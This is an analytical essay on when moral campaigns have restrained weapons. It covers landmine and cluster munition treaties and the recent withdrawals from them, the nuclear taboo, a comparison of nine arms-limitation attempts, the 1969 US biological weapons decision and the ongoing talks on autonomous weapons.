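Most governments that join a weapons ban obey it, but that alone does not show that the ban changed anything. Suppose 80 out of 100 states have no use for landmines and 20 rely on them. If the 80 join a ban and the 20 stay out, no member will use mines and every non-member will, so the ban will look effective even if it changed no state's behaviour. Researchers call this a selection problem, because states choose whether to join.

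An agreement's effect shows more clearly when a state gives up something it had been doing. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear bombs in the atmosphere in 1963, but they could continue underground, so self-interest is enough to explain their restraint. The ban on blinding lasers has few suspected breaches, but hardly any army had wanted to blind people. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions are better tests, because many armies owned these weapons and some have recently wanted them back.

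### Pledges by governments and by rebels

Gleditsch, Hug, Schubiger and Wucherpfennig tried to establish in a 2018 study whether signing an agreement changes behaviour or whether those who sign were already willing to comply (summarised in Peace Science Digest's *Influencing Armed Nonstate Actors to Comply with Humanitarian Norms*). They compared the landmine treaty with a similar pledge for armed groups. Only states can join the treaty, so in 2000 the organisation Geneva Call began asking rebels to sign a "deed of commitment" to give up mines.

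The researchers analysed each pledge with two models. The simple one compared mine use by signatories and non-signatories. The more complex one allowed for the possibility that whatever led a government or group to sign also affected whether it used mines later. In the simple model, governments that had signed were less likely to use mines. This effect disappeared in the complex model, because governments that had not used mines before were more likely both to sign and to comply. For armed groups, signing seemed to make no difference in the simple model, but in the complex one it made a group less likely to use mines.

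One possible reason is that rebels have more to gain from a good reputation. A government already has a seat at the United Nations, while an armed group that wants recognition has to earn it. The rebels' pledge may also have affected governments. A government that had used mines was generally less likely to sign the treaty, but not if the armed groups connected with its conflict had already signed the pledge. In that case, the government may have worried less about giving up a weapon that its opponents had renounced.

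The finding on governments weakens the campaigners' case, but it does not show that the treaty had no effect. In the same study, governments were less likely to use mines when more countries had ratified the treaty. If a widely ratified treaty restrains members and non-members alike, comparing the two will miss much of its effect. But the number of ratifications also rose over time, so other changes since the 1990s could explain part of this result.

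Finland and Poland both gave up weapons they had wanted. Finland stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997, joined in 2012 and finished destroying a stockpile of one million mines in 2015. Poland had destroyed more than a million by 2016, according to Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025).

### How the mine ban affected the United States

Bower argued in earlier work on norms without the great powers that the mine ban influenced even states that rejected it. The United States is the most important example. Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that from the 1990s until 2024 the country transferred no mines that the treaty prohibits, made no new ones and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. It also gave more money for mine clearance than any other country. Similarly, France stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere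 in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand had taken it to the International Court of Justice, and China stopped in 1980, although neither ever joined the 1963 test ban treaty.

In *Entrapping Gulliver*, Bower explains the American case as rhetorical entrapment, the process Petrova saw in Britain's change of policy on cluster munitions. Campaigners and sympathetic politicians kept drawing officials into arguments about the harm mines did to civilians. To deflect criticism, successive administrations gradually accepted that this harm was the main issue, while still rejecting the treaty. They then had to look for alternatives and adjust military doctrine and purchasing, which left later administrations with fewer options. An earlier policy had favoured "smart" mines that destroy or deactivate themselves, to reduce the danger to civilians while keeping the military benefit. In 2014 President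 Obama went much further and renounced anti-personnel mines everywhere except Korea.

The American armed forces still saw a use for mines. In March 2014, months before Obama's decision, the most senior American officer, General Martin Dempsey, called them "an important tool", as the Heritage Foundation (2022) recorded. This supports Bower's explanation. However, Congress had suspended exports in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the treaty did not cause the suspension. American forces also spent most of the period fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan, where they had little need for minefields, so restraint was easier than it would have been in a war against a large army.

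The entrapment did not last. Past presidents' statements constrain an administration only if it minds being called inconsistent. President Trump lifted Obama's restrictions on anti-personnel mines in 2020 and President Biden restored them in 2022, but in late 2024 Biden made what his administration called a "limited exception" and sent mines to Ukraine. On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded the 2022 policy. Abramson reports that Hegseth's directive allows the United States to use mines anywhere in the world and lets regional commanders decide where and when to lay "non-persistent" ones, which the treaty also bans.

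### The withdrawals from the mine ban

No state left the mine ban in its first 26 years. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February.

Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states all cited the threat from Russia when they decided to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Russia has never joined the treaty and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. In March 2025 ministers from Poland and the Baltic states argued that security in their region had fundamentally deteriorated and that their forces needed more freedom to choose how to defend NATO's eastern border. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start producing mines.

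The treaty's rules may have encouraged them to leave early. A withdrawal cannot take effect while a state is at war, so a government that fears invasion has to leave while still at peace.

Critics replied that mines would endanger the departing states' own civilians. Human Rights Watch, which helped found the landmine campaign, pointed out that Finnish and Polish authorities still receive requests to clear explosives left over from the Second World War. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned that the withdrawals could undermine two decades of protection for civilians. African states led by South Africa asked the five states to reconsider, and 101 Nobel laureates, including the former Polish president Lech Wałęsa, signed an appeal against leaving.

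The critics are more convincing about the danger mines pose to civilians than about their military value. At the treaty's annual meeting in December 2025, some delegations dismissed any military benefit as too small to justify the harm. But the ICRC's 1996 study had accepted that mines could be marginally useful to disciplined armies on a fairly static front, such as a fortified border in Finland or Poland. The threat from Russia still did not make withdrawal inevitable, since Norway also borders Russia and stayed in the treaty.

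The stigma had some effect on how the five states left. They put the decision to their parliaments, gave notice and waited until they were legally free before acquiring mines. But they faced little penalty for leaving. The remaining members expressed only "regret" in their final report, and New Zealand complained on behalf of several countries that this was too weak. Finland and Poland had destroyed their stockpiles and will have to build new ones, so the treaty will continue to affect their arsenals for some time.

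### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty

Ukraine is a member of the Mine Ban Treaty, but it has used anti-personnel mines since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 and accepted American ones in 2024. The treaty does not let members leave during a war, so in July 2025 Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty instead, citing the general law on treaties.

The other members of the mine ban treaty rejected Ukraine's suspension of it in December, stating that the ban "does not allow the suspension of its operation". Mine Action Review's *Ukraine* calls Ukraine's use, production and stockpiling of mines the most serious violations in the treaty's history, but notes that Russia has used mines on a far greater scale. By August 2026 Ukraine had not given formal notice of withdrawal.

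Ukraine laid mines, as realists would expect of a state fighting for survival, although its search for a legal justification suggests that it still cared how other governments saw its conduct.

### Cluster munitions inside and outside the treaty

Members of the cluster munitions treaty have a better record. Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026) reports no confirmed case of a member using, making or transferring the weapons after joining. Forty-two members have destroyed all the stocks they declared, a total of 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million bomblets. According to UN News (2025), 18 countries have stopped production, and all except Argentina are members.

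These findings come from Cluster Munition Monitor, an annual report by the campaign that promoted the treaty. The campaign wants the treaty to look successful, but it also has good reason to expose violations, as the Monitor's sister publication on landmines did in Ukraine's case. Official information is less complete, because only about half of the members regularly submit the annual reports that the treaty requires, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the latest findings.

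This good record is partly explained by which states chose to join, and armies would soon have replaced some of the destroyed weapons anyway because they were old. Britain's case is harder to explain in these ways because it had tried to keep the M85.

The norm against cluster munitions looks weak outside the treaty. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used them during the period the 2026 report covers. The United States announced at least seven transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions States Should Uphold Ban Treaty* (2025). In August 2026 the United States told Congress it planned to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 more American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye. One of the companies involved is from Bulgaria, a member of the treaty, which forbids its members to help with such transfers.

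The United States has changed its stated position as well as its conduct. In December 2025 it voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty. Russia cast the only other vote against, while 138 states voted in favour, including 25 that are not parties to the treaty. Israel announced in 2020 that its last manufacturer had stopped making cluster munitions, but has since resumed production under a three-year contract to supply the United States.

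On 6 March 2025 Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munitions treaty, again because of Russia. At least 47 countries condemned the decision, but less than four months later Lithuania gave notice that it was also leaving the mine ban.

### Why casualty figures are a poor measure of compliance

Campaigners often use casualty figures to show how well the bans are working. The latest figures are bad for both weapons.

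| | Landmines and unexploded ordnance | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded casualties, 2025 | 6,929 | 1,063 |
| Change from 2024 | up 10% | up almost 240% |
| Civilian share | 84% | 87% |
| Highest national total | Myanmar, 1,891 | Ukraine, 927 |
| Treaty members, late 2026 | 162 | 112 |

The landmine figures come from Landmine Monitor 2026, as reported in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) and MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). They cover people killed or injured by any unexploded ordnance, including ordinary shells and bombs, which neither treaty bans.

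Mines also injure people long after armies lay them, so casualties can rise even if nobody lays new ones. In Syria they rose by more than 50% in 2025, to 1,602, because civilians were returning home after the fall of the Assad government. A new minefield may also injure no one for years if everyone knows about it and avoids it.

The totals also depend heavily on a few wars in countries that have not joined the relevant treaty. Myanmar and Syria, which have not joined the mine ban, account for just over half of the 6,929 casualties. Attacks in Myanmar and Ukraine, both outside the cluster munitions treaty, caused 946 of the 1,063 cluster munition casualties. The cluster munition total can therefore more than triple in a year even if every member obeys the treaty. Many casualties also go unrecorded, so better reporting can look like an increase in harm.

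A more useful measure is the number of governments that use a weapon. Landmine Monitor 2026 found new use of anti-personnel mines by five governments: Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran. Of the five, only Ukraine is a member of the Mine Ban Treaty. The report also found new use in twelve countries by armed groups, which a treaty between states does not directly control.

The amount of land cleared is another useful measure, though it depends on money as well as commitment. Thirty-one members of the mine ban treaty had finished clearing their territory by late 2025, according to Landmine Monitor (2025). But the amount of land released as safe fell in 2025, and at least 65 countries and other areas still have mines or probably do. The United States' freeze on foreign aid in February 2025 interrupted the clearance of cluster munitions in several regions.

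### Whether a taboo prevents nuclear war

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The treaty banning these weapons was adopted only in 2017, so it cannot explain most of that record. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes much of the restraint to a taboo, a widely shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is unacceptable.

In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Tannenwald examines wars in which the United States fought opponents that had no nuclear weapons. Fear of retaliation can explain why Washington and Moscow never attacked each other, but it is a weaker explanation for American restraint in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. Some of the best evidence for the taboo comes from officials who resented it, because they had no reason to invent an obstacle to their own policy. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they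 would somehow have to destroy the taboo on atomic weapons. By the Gulf War of 1991, officials hardly considered using nuclear weapons. Tannenwald gives the anti-nuclear movement and states without the weapons much of the credit for this change. If that is right, the taboo is the most important achievement of any of these campaigns.

Military calculation could explain much of this record. In Korea and Vietnam, American leaders had to consider how the Soviet Union and China might respond. Colin Powell, the top American officer in 1991, later recalled a staff study which found that seriously damaging even one Iraqi armoured division would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. Leaders may also have wanted to avoid setting a precedent that would one day hurt their own country.

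Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested whether ordinary Americans had absorbed a taboo against using nuclear weapons. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), they asked people to read an invented news story about a laboratory in Syria where al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb. The United States could attack it with nuclear or conventional missiles, and either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians. The nuclear attack always had a 90% chance of success, but the conventional attack's chance varied between groups. When both had a 90% chance, about 19% of people preferred the nuclear attack. When the conventional attack had only a 45% chance, about 51% did. If people regarded using nuclear weapons as taboo, their preference should not have depended so much on which attack was more likely to succeed.

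Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) reports a 2015 survey that used a harsher scenario. In it, Iran had attacked an American aircraft carrier, and the invasion that followed had stalled after 10,000 American deaths. Respondents chose between continuing the invasion, which was expected to kill 20,000 more Americans, and dropping a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad, which would kill 100,000 civilians, in the hope of forcing a surrender. About 56% preferred the bomb. When the expected civilian toll was two million, about 48% still preferred it, and close to 60% said they would approve if the president ordered the strike.

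These experiments are strong evidence that the American public would not reliably stop a president from using nuclear weapons. They are weaker evidence about presidents and their advisers, whom Tannenwald mostly studied. Someone answering a survey risks nothing and can assume that the story's estimates are correct, whereas a president would have to worry about allies, retaliation and being wrong. A taboo among leaders could therefore survive without much public support, although a leader who did not share it would face less resistance at home than Eisenhower expected.

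Russia's war in Ukraine fits both explanations. Since 2022 Russian leaders have repeatedly made nuclear threats against Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, but they have not carried out a nuclear strike, even when their forces were retreating. In November 2022 the leaders of the G20 countries, including China and India, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible", so Russia had reason to expect that its most important partners would object. It also had reason to fear that NATO would enter the war, and a nuclear strike on widely dispersed Ukrainian troops might have gained it little.

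## The conditions under which moral authorities had influence

Moral authorities made at least nine serious attempts to limit weapons between 1945 and 2017. Five of these attempts helped change the conduct of a government that had the weapon or was about to buy it, and four did not. Seven conditions were present, at least in part, in all five successes, and most of them were missing or incomplete in at least one of the failures.

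- *Provable harm*: people outside the campaign can check the evidence of the damage a weapon does, or experts with no stake in the campaign accept a forecast of it.
- *Clear object*: a text can describe what it forbids well enough that two governments that disagree about the ban would still agree on what it covers.
- *Low utility*: the forces that own the weapon have another way to do most of its job, or their own officials doubt that it works. The test is what officials believed before the campaign, because any weapon that a state has given up can look useless in hindsight.
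- *Trusted speakers*: the people making the case know the subject, have a reputation that officials respect, and can reach the officials who will decide before they do so.
- *Leading government*: at least one government hosts talks, drafts a text or sets a deadline, and does more than vote in favour.
- *No veto*: opponents have no power to stop the decision, or choose not to use it.
- *Home pressure*: in at least one state that owns the weapon, voters, legislators or veterans can make it costly for leaders to keep it.

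In the table, "partly" means that a condition held for only some of the states or some of the time, or that officials disagreed about it.

| Attempt | Provable harm | Clear object | Low utility | Trusted speakers | Leading government | No veto | Home pressure | Did owners change their conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals against using the atomic bomb, 1945 | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |
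| Partial test ban, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Missile defence treaty, 1972 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Cluster munitions, 1970s | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Nuclear freeze, 1980–84 | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | No |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Landmines, 1997 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, some |
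| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, some |
| Nuclear ban, 2017 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |

### Ratings that could go either way

The freeze and the nuclear ban get a "yes" for provable harm because nobody disputes what a nuclear explosion does to a city. Supporters of deterrence argue that the weapons are useful because they prevent such explosions. The test ban also gets a "yes" because scientists had measured exposure to fallout and parents objected to the exposure itself, although nobody had shown that fallout had made a particular child ill.

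Utility is the hardest condition to rate. Soviet leaders valued missile defence when many American scientists thought it useless. Military experts unanimously defended landmines in 1994, and Britain tried until the last days of the Dublin talks to keep a cluster munition it had fired in Iraq. Yet both weapons had lost much of their purpose in Europe when the Soviet threat disappeared. All three therefore get "partly". The "no" for cluster munitions in the 1970s is the least certain rating in the table. American forces had just used them heavily in Vietnam and NATO still faced Soviet tank armies, but there is little direct evidence of how hard officials thought these munitions would be to replace.

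The laser ban counts as having no veto only because the United States stopped objecting three weeks before the conference. In Oslo in 1997, a two-thirds majority could overrule opponents of the landmine ban. A campaign has to persuade an objecting government to drop its opposition in the first case, whereas in the second, friendly governments can remove the veto by writing the rules of the conference.

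The nuclear ban gets a "no" for domestic pressure because no campaign in a nuclear-armed state was strong enough to threaten the government. Dutch campaigners did make their government attend the talks, but the Netherlands owns no nuclear weapons.

### Which conditions look necessary

Since every success had all seven conditions at least in part, the table alone cannot show that any of them is dispensable. Comparisons between negotiations that differed in only a few conditions are more informative. In May 1996 governments in Geneva adopted weak rules on landmines by consensus. Sixteen months later in Oslo they agreed on a complete ban. The weapon, the campaigners and most of the evidence were the same, but a core group now led the talks and nobody had a veto. Negotiations on cluster munitions followed the same course between Geneva in 2006 and Dublin in 2008. These two comparisons are the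 best reasons to think that a strong treaty needs both a leading government and a forum that opponents will not or cannot block.

Left-of-centre parties also took office in Britain and France in mid-1997, between the Geneva and Oslo negotiations. Price notes that several campaigns of the 1990s benefited from similar changes of government across the Western democracies, and asks whether the decade was an anomaly. The nuclear ban had both a leading government and an open forum, but no country with nuclear weapons disarmed, which shows how little those two conditions can achieve alone.

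Campaigners who face a veto could instead accept a weak text and try to strengthen it later. Price finds some support for this in human rights work, where Amnesty International used modest UN resolutions as a basis for more specific rules, but points out that researchers would also have to count the weak norms that disappeared. The record on weapons is discouraging. States took 16 years to strengthen the 1980 rules on mines, and the new rules still fell short of a ban. Cluster munitions, which the same convention left out, stayed unregulated for 28 years.

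A clear object is probably necessary too, though the argument for this is mostly logical, because a government cannot obey a limit, or be caught breaking it, if nobody knows what the limit covers. Every attempt in the table had an object that was at least partly clear. The freeze had the least clear one, and its wording was loose enough that the House of Representatives could endorse it in May 1983 and vote money for a new missile later that month.

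Provable harm seems to help a campaign get heard but not to decide the outcome, since the campaigns for a nuclear freeze and a nuclear ban had it and still failed. A forecast of harm can be enough, as it was with laser weapons and missile defence. A trusted speaker is necessary almost by definition, because a limit that nobody argued for would not be an example of moral influence. Speakers differed in their access to decision-makers, which the scientists of 1945 lacked.

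Mass protest seems the easiest condition to replace. The freeze movement drew huge crowds but won only a non-binding resolution, while a few members of Congress, veterans and researchers were enough to help stop the laser rifle. Soviet leaders accepted limits on tests and interceptors without any public campaign at home. Price's review suggests this is because allies inside the target state are usually crucial, and without them, the only route is through leaders who care about their country's reputation. In the Soviet case, scientists whom the leaders trusted provided another route.

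### Why some weapons never get a campaign

Somebody acted in all nine attempts, but many weapons have never faced a serious campaign. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, Carpenter (2011) asked why campaigners had campaigned against landmines and blinding lasers but had given little serious attention to autonomous weapons or depleted uranium, a dense metal used in armour-piercing shells. Carpenter argues that a few organisations with many links to others, such as leading charities and international bodies, act as gatekeepers. Smaller groups, donors and diplomats take a cause seriously when these gatekeepers adopt it, but if they decline, the people who first raised it seldom make progress, however good their arguments.

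Part of the explanation therefore lies in what happened before governments had to make a decision. They never had to refuse a ban on most of the neglected weapons, because nobody influential asked them for one. The political science blog Duck of Minerva includes fuel-air explosives, which ignite a cloud of fuel, and weapons designed to cause pain among the problematic weapons that have had less attention than landmines.

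Gatekeepers may also have good reasons to decline an issue. The long-term health effects of depleted uranium are hard to establish, so a sensible organisation might have avoided the issue for lack of provable harm. Carpenter's comparison shows that the leading organisations' choices matter, but it is harder to separate those choices from the strength of the evidence they had. These choices can also change. In April 2013, two years after Carpenter's article, a coalition launched a campaign against autonomous weapons.

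Krause compared campaigns from landmines to nuclear abolition and tentatively concluded that they benefit from uncertainty among policymakers, a chance to reframe the issue, substantial resources and strategic partnerships. What hinders them is vague goals, the absence of states, and "policy stovepipes", meaning officials who work in separate compartments. Much of this matches the seven conditions. Partnerships combine trusted speakers with a leading government, and vague goals are the opposite of a clear object. Reframing landmines as a question for foreign and aid ministries, as well as for military engineers, broke down one of these compartments.

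The evidence that influence depended on resources is weaker. The Cluster Munition Coalition was still short of money two years before it won, and the ICRC's main tools against laser weapons included expert reports and a brochure. Money surely helps, but governments also provided these campaigns with diplomats, conference halls and publicity, so working with governments may have mattered more than the campaigns' own funds.

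Krause's most useful addition is policy uncertainty, which explains why a weapon's usefulness can be open to argument. Defence ministries had never collected much evidence on whether landmines worked or how often bomblets failed, so officials had little with which to counter the evidence outsiders produced. Nuclear-armed governments, by contrast, have had a settled doctrine for decades, so campaigners against nuclear weapons faced officials who already had an answer, even if nobody could prove it.

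### An outside check: biological weapons in 1969

The seven conditions come from these nine attempts, so testing them requires a different case. The American decision to give up biological weapons is a useful check, since a scientist had a large part in it and the weapon was far from useless.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist known for an experiment on how DNA copies itself, co-wrote a letter to President Johnson in 1967. It asked Johnson to review American policy on chemical and biological weapons and not to use them in Vietnam, and 5,000 scientists signed it, according to Harvard Magazine's *A celebration of Matthew Meselson* (2018). An introduction to Meselson in *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare* records that he briefed members of Congress in private on 30 April 1969. He also wrote papers for Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser.

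That November Nixon ended the offensive biological programme and renounced the weapons without waiting for any other country. In an interview with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Meselson recalled that Nixon also decided to seek Senate approval of the 1925 Geneva Protocol and to support a British proposal for a treaty against even developing or acquiring biological weapons. According to Meselson, Nixon had "little hesitation" once the question reached him. If so, getting a president to consider an old programme was harder than persuading him to end it, which fits what Carpenter found about agendas.

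The announcement left unclear whether it covered toxins, which are poisons that living things produce but that chemists can also make in a laboratory. Some months later Nixon ended military work on them too. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* attributes that second decision to Meselson alone. The claim needs some caution because it introduces an interview with Meselson, but one well-placed expert could plausibly have had the most effect on a narrow technical question that the main decision had left open.

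Most of the conditions were present when Nixon decided to close the American biological weapons programme. Experts could forecast the harm, officials could define the weapons once they had decided how to treat toxins, and Meselson had knowledge and access. There was also pressure at home, and Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* names criticism of American herbicides in Vietnam as another likely reason for the decision. But Nixon did not need a forum free of vetoes, because a president can close a programme without asking other governments. Such a forum therefore seems necessary for a treaty but not for every change in conduct.

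The case also shows that a weapon of "low utility" can be effective, provided the state has a substitute for it. Secret American field trials had demonstrated that biological weapons could kill on a massive scale. According to Issues in Science and Technology, Nixon's renunciation was partly an attempt to mislead other countries into thinking the weapons were not worth the effort. American planners feared that hostile poor countries would acquire a cheap alternative to the atomic bomb. The United States already had nuclear weapons, so it could do without biological ones, and it stood to gain if other countries gave them up too.

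The New York Times (1994) concluded that perceptions of national interest, "not philanthropy", had restrained the superpowers, and that Nixon and Meselson had done more than most to shape those perceptions. That describes Meselson's influence fairly. But the newspaper's claim that both superpowers had made only half-hearted efforts was too generous to the Soviet Union, which joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. No Soviet scientist had comparable success in Moscow, and the convention had no inspectors to expose the violation.

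### Does low utility explain everything?

Realists can point out that low utility fits every outcome in the table. All four failures involved weapons marked "no" in that column, and all five successes involved weapons marked at least "partly". No government in the table gave up a weapon that its leaders thought vital. The recent departures from the landmine treaty also support the realist view. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states had become more afraid of Russia, while the weapon and the arguments against it had hardly changed.

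But other explanations fit the cases just as well. Every success fully met the condition of having trusted speakers, which the failures met only in part. All the successes, and none of the failures, also combined freedom from vetoes with at least some domestic pressure. A realist would answer that these conditions follow from a weapon's low utility, since officials who care little about a weapon listen to critics and let treaties pass. That is plausible for the United States and lasers, but it does not explain the landmine talks in Oslo, where the rules kept opponents from blocking a treaty they cared about a great deal.

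The main problem with the claim that utility explains everything is that it doesn't account for timing. Lasers had not become less useful when the United States changed its position in 1995, nor had cluster munitions when Britain did in 2008. Low utility made both changes possible, but something else must explain when they happened. Depleted uranium weapons are replaceable, yet there is no worldwide ban on them. Germany's army uses tungsten for the same purpose, although some armies consider it less effective.

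A deeper objection is that campaigners can change how useful a weapon appears. Petrova (2018), in *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*, rejects the view that states ban only militarily useless weapons. "Immanent critique" means judging people by principles they already accept. Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions compared the armies' own claim to spare civilians with what the weapons did. This moved the debate about these weapons from closed military circles to the public. Petrova thinks the resulting treaties restrained American policy and made it look less legitimate.

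This objection works better for some weapons than for others. Officers could change their minds about mines because the evidence that mines were useful was weak, which fits Krause's point about uncertainty. Nobody has persuaded a nuclear-armed government to abandon deterrence in the same way. Low or doubtful utility therefore seems necessary, but not sufficient, for moral authorities to have influence. They can increase doubt about a weapon's usefulness and get governments to act on it, but they have not made a government give up a weapon it was still convinced it needed.

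### How much nine attempts can prove

Seven conditions with three possible ratings each can combine in 2,187 ways, but the nine attempts include only seven different combinations. The test ban has the same ratings as the laser ban, and the landmine ban has the same ratings as the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. With so little variation, several explanations will always fit, and changing one doubtful rating can change which one fits best. For example, if cluster munitions in the 1970s were rated "partly" replaceable, as they were for 2008, low utility would no longer separate the successes from the failures.

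The attempts are not independent either. Many landmine campaigners went on to campaign against cluster munitions, and ICAN copied the landmine campaign. A method that worked once because of the unusual politics of the 1990s could therefore appear in several attempts and look like a general rule. Raters also know how each attempt ended, so they may find a "trusted speaker" more easily in a campaign that won.

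Most of the cases are well documented because they produced treaties. Price does not think this selection invalidates research on activism, and argues that scholars who want to show that moral campaigns can succeed need not also gather evidence for the sceptics. That is reasonable for refuting the claim that such campaigns never matter, since one clear success is enough. It works less well for finding the conditions of success, because a feature that all the successes share may be just as common among failures that nobody has studied.

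In 1899, before air forces existed, governments at The Hague agreed to ban dropping explosives from balloons for five years. The harm was easy to forecast and the object was clear, but when the ban came up for renewal in 1907, France, Germany and Russia did not sign, and within a decade aircraft were bombing cities. More failures like this would probably strengthen the case that low military utility is necessary, and more of Carpenter's neglected weapons might show that it is far from sufficient.

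The successes also depended mostly on democracies, where campaigners could publish evidence and lobby legislators. The main exceptions are the Soviet cases, which relied on scientists with unusual access to a few leaders. Price calls the lack of research on activism in China a significant gap. A condition such as domestic pressure may therefore explain policy changes in the United States and Britain better than it explains those in states generally.

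## Autonomous weapons: the first test on AI

The campaign against autonomous weapons has applied the methods of the laser and landmine campaigns to a weapon that can use AI. Its outcome is still open and the seven conditions were not drawn from it, so it can serve as a test of them.

American warships have carried autonomous weapons since about 1980. These guns can detect an incoming missile and fire at it by themselves, because a sailor would react too slowly. AI lets software recognise not only a missile over open sea but also a truck in a busy street or a running person.

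### The campaign and the talks in Geneva

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London in April 2013. Many of its founders had worked on earlier arms limits, among them Human Rights Watch, Mines Action Canada, Pugwash and the successor to the Dutch peace group IKV. They wanted a treaty before armies adopted autonomous weapons.

Autonomous weapons got onto the agenda of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) quickly. In November 2013 its members agreed to discuss them informally the following May, according to Mines Action Canada's *Lessons from Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* (2014). Progress then slowed. A formal group of government experts first met in 2017, and it was 2023 before governments told it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". That wording, recorded in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support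 elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), left open whether the instrument would be binding.

The group's Dutch chair developed a draft known as the rolling text. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 states agreed. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, but Løvold describes the report as heavily watered down.

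### What the Red Cross would ban and restrict

The ICRC began with expert meetings, as it had with blinding lasers. It held them in 2014 and 2016, and in May 2021 it called for new binding rules.

The ICRC starts its reasoning from how autonomous weapons work. The user gives the weapon a general description of a target, such as a shape, a heat signature or a way of moving. The weapon then strikes whatever its sensors match to that description, so the user does not know exactly what, when or where it will hit. An anti-personnel mine is a crude version, because anything heavy enough sets it off.

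The ICRC proposed two bans and a set of restrictions:

- A ban on autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will hit cannot direct it at fighters and away from civilians, as the rule of distinction requires.
- A ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Soldiers who are wounded or surrendering have legal protection, which software may fail to recognise. The ICRC also thinks it wrong in itself to leave a decision to kill to a machine.
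- Limits on all the others. Armies could aim them only at objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or missiles, and only for a limited time, in a limited area and away from civilians. A person would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off.

These rules would let a navy keep its missile defences. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has called for nearly the same two bans.

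The legal argument for the ban on targeting people would lose much of its force if software became better than soldiers at recognising a surrender, but the ethical argument would not. Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser quoted in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), said the problem was not "something that you can fix with better technology". However, a sceptical defence ministry cannot measure an ethical claim as it can measure strontium in teeth or count duds in a field.

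### How far the laser precedent helps

From the start, campaigners have relied on the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent. In its 2014 memorandum to CCW delegates, Mines Action Canada argued that the laser protocol had stopped American and Chinese programmes before anyone used the weapons in war, while leaving armies free to use lasers for other purposes. The ICRC made a similar case in August 2026, warning that the risks of autonomous weapons would be far harder to contain once armies had deployed them widely (ICRC 2026).

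The comparison is weakest on military utility. According to the memorandum, delegates in 1995 put military considerations aside because the harm was so overwhelming, and their successors should do the same. But the Pentagon gave up blinding lasers after finding no military requirement for them, whereas autonomous weapons have an obvious use. In Ukraine both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and a drone that can finish an attack alone is much harder to stop. Autonomy also lets one soldier direct many drones at once.

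The harm from autonomous weapons is also harder to prove. The ICRC's eye doctors could describe what a laser would do to a retina. An autonomous drone kills with the same explosive as any other drone, so campaigners have to show that removing the human decision makes the killing worse or more frequent. NPR cites a UN finding that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, but humans controlled those drones. Activists told ABC News that drones that can strike on their own have appeared in a few conflicts. Even so, investigators can rarely establish whether a person approved a particular strike.

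The blinding laser precedent has also weakened over time. States agreed a treaty on blinding lasers just over six years after an ICRC expert meeting. In 2014 the campaign against autonomous weapons could still ask for a ban before deployment, but twelve years later armies are testing early versions in battle.

The precedent is more useful as a guide to drafting. Sweden and others addressed American concerns about other military lasers by limiting the protocol to weapons that attack people's eyes. The ICRC's proposal has the same structure. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and set looser rules for the others.

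### A function and not a type of weapon

In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. They concluded that it had copied a strategy poorly suited to autonomous weapons.

Their central argument is that autonomy is a function, not a type of weapon. A landmine is an object that people can photograph, count and destroy. Autonomous targeting can be added to almost any drone, missile or gun, and a software update may allow a drone that needed its operator's approval to act without it. An inspector could not see the difference by looking at the drone. This makes it hard to say exactly what a treaty would ban or what the public should find repugnant.

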